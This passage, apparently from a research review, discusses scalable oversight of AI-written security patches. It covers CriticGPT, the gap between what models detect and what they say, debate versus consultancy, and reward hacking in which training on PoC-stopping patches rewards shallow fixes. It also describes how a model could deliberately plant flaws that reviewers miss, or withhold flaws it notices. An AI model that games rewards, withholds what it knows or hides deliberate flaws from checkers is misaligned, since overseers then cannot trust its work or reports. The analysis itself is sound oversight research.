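McAleese and colleagues then tried the method on code. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to comment on code written by ChatGPT. In most training cases, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained the critic to write critiques that would score well. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect this was because raters agree less when they have no known bug to look for.

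Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on naturally occurring ones. But CriticGPT also reported more bugs that did not exist. When contractors started from its draft, they often deleted comments and less often added their own. The resulting reviews were much more thorough than those the contractors wrote alone. They were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and had fewer false alarms. So the contractors mainly removed false alarms and caught few additional bugs.

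In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a certain folder. The function checked whether the file's path began with the folder's path. CriticGPT pointed out that files in another folder with a similar name could pass this check. The developers of plexus-utils left the same gap in their 2016 fix.

These results are too old to show what current models can do, but the limits that McAleese and colleagues list are still relevant to patches. The code was short, the critic could not explore a project, and the researchers did not study bugs spread across many lines of a program. An incomplete security patch often has that kind of bug, with a second route to the flaw in another file.

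### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

A person can use a model's criticism only if the model puts it into words. Saunders and colleagues tested how much gets lost at that step. They trained each model to answer questions, to give a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer has a flaw, and to describe a flaw. They then compared the quality of the answers from three procedures:

- G (generator): take a single answer.
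- D (discriminator): write two answers and keep the one that the model's verdict favours.
- C (critique): write two answers, have the model criticise both, and keep the one whose criticism a person finds less serious.

If using the model's verdict (D) produces better answers than using its written criticism (C), the verdict contains information that the criticism lacks. D did better on summaries and 3-SAT, while C did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models got larger.

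Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not or cannot express. They also offer a less interesting explanation. The model might recognise the writing style of someone whose summaries often have faults, and judge a summary to be poor without finding any fault in it.

Something similar may happen in patch review. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Airbnb's code, it repeatedly opened the file with the dangerous YAML function and reported nothing. We can't tell from the records whether it missed the problem or noticed it and didn't report it.

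In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model comments on a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model revises it. The comments improved the stronger model's answers on reasoning and alignment tests, and training on the best of them brought further gains. This suggests that a weaker model can help even when its judgments are unreliable, because it only has to suggest a useful change. But the gains depended heavily on the quality of the comments, and the training tests covered following instructions and answering science questions, which are easier to score than a patch.

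When a developer questions an assistant about its own fix, they are taking part in what researchers call a consultancy, where one model argues for its answer to a less capable judge. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, judges were less accurate in consultancies than in debates when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Human judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

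The paper keeps the single model, because people usually work with one, but bases acceptance of an answer only on the checks it has passed. Each check must have a limited chance of passing a false claim. That chance is hard to establish for patches, because a developer fixing a new flaw has no set of known failures to calculate it from.

### When the author is more capable than the checker

Scalable oversight is also meant to work when the overseer is weaker than the system it supervises. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap between a model and its overseer. The patching studies do not measure this relationship. Many use an author and a checker of similar ability, or the same model in both roles, so they provide little evidence about what would happen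 if authors improved much faster than checkers.

A small gap in ability matters less when the check is simple. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes prover-verifier games, in which a capable model must produce solutions that a less capable one can verify. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. The agent has to declare its data types and write rules that each part of the program must obey. A weaker model can then check the code against those rules without understanding everything the code does. In OpenSSL, one such rule might be that a heartbeat reply never copies more bytes than the request contained.

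*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that people check project decisions and contracts (statements of what a piece of code must do) and leave individual code changes to machines. Decisions and contracts are shorter, more stable and far fewer than code changes. The paper also says people should keep the authority to make project decisions even if an agent can predict the consequences better. It labels both proposals as opinion.

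PHP's `range()` function shows how this could work. A design document said how the function should treat a digit in quotes, so a checker with that document could have rejected the defensive patch without knowing the maintainers' fix. But the old test suite did not include the rule, and many projects have no such document. The approach therefore moves much of the difficulty to the earlier step of writing down the right rule.

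### Rewarding patches that pass a weak check

A weak check does more harm if it also determines what future models learn. Le and colleagues raise this risk because developers increasingly train models on successful benchmark runs. A model may learn by imitating those runs or through reinforcement, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

If the reward depends only on stopping the PoC, a guard at the crash site gets the same reward as a repair of the root cause. The guard is often easier to find because the crash report shows where the crash happened, so a model that tries many repairs would often find one. Each time it did, training would make similar patches more likely.

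In the experiment by Le and colleagues, about a third of Claude Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the PoC failed the maintainers' tests. A developer who used all the patches that stopped the PoC as examples of good repairs would include those failed patches.

These scoring mistakes consistently favour shallow patches, so they don't partly cancel out over many examples as random mistakes would. Le and colleagues warn that training amplifies such biases. The model also learns not to write tests if the scoring software rejects a correct patch because the agent had added its own test to the same file.

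Better tests would reduce this risk. In 734 results, Le and colleagues found only one patch that passed the maintainers' tests without stopping the PoC, so these stricter tests rarely miss a bad patch that the PoC catches. Training can use old vulnerabilities, which often have maintainers' tests. Some good patches would still fail because a test was too narrow, and a model could learn to pass the stricter tests without fixing the flaw.

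The training risk is a well-reasoned prediction, but Le and colleagues did not train a model to test it. Among patches that stopped the PoC, Opus 4.7's failed the maintainers' tests less often than Sonnet 4.0's, so their results don't suggest that newer models write shallower patches. But other improvements may have outweighed any harm from weak rewards, and outsiders do not know how Anthropic scored patches in training.

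The papers on AI critics raise the same concern about human ratings. Saunders and colleagues warn that if people check carelessly, a model may learn to give answers that look good but have systematic flaws. An AI critic could reduce this problem, but McAleese and colleagues note that it could also introduce consistent biases. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better-trained models, because testing this by training models with and without the critic's help was too expensive. If the model that writes the patches also supplies the reward, the reward won't penalize any flaw that the model regularly overlooks.

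### How much does patching say about other work?

Patching may be one of the easier kinds of work to oversee, because people can run the code, attack it and compare it with years of earlier repairs. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for supervising a model's intermediate steps comes mainly from mathematics and code. That method works best when somebody can verify the answer at each step, and open-ended work often has no such answer. A policy recommendation or a long-term research plan, for example, has no equivalent of a PoC.

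If patching is a favourable case for scalable oversight, its failure rates are reason to worry about other kinds of work. Team Atlanta concluded that only manual review could catch the wrong patches that had passed every automatic check. People would have to review even more in work that has no automatic checks.

In another respect, patching is unusually demanding. An attacker needs only one route that the patch missed, while a report with one weak paragraph can still be useful. Several of the studies also deliberately chose difficult flaws. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to other kinds of work, where results could be better or worse.

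These studies provide little evidence about deception, because most of the failures look like mistakes, such as a misread cause or a missed file. An agent that stops work once the PoC no longer succeeds may have done a shallow job without hiding anything. A model that deliberately wrote a bad patch could choose flaws that the reviewer is likely to miss, so a checker that catches most honest mistakes might catch few deliberate flaws.

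The two older studies of critics come somewhat closer to this situation. Saunders and colleagues included misleading summaries with deliberate faults in their experiment. McAleese and colleagues asked their contractors to plant bugs that a critic missed in at least one of three attempts. In both studies, though, the flaws were written by people who were helping with the research.

Checks that run the program are less affected by a persuasive but dishonest explanation. If an attack still works, the patch has failed, whatever its author intended. Failed attacks are weaker evidence of safety if the author may have known which ones the checker would try.
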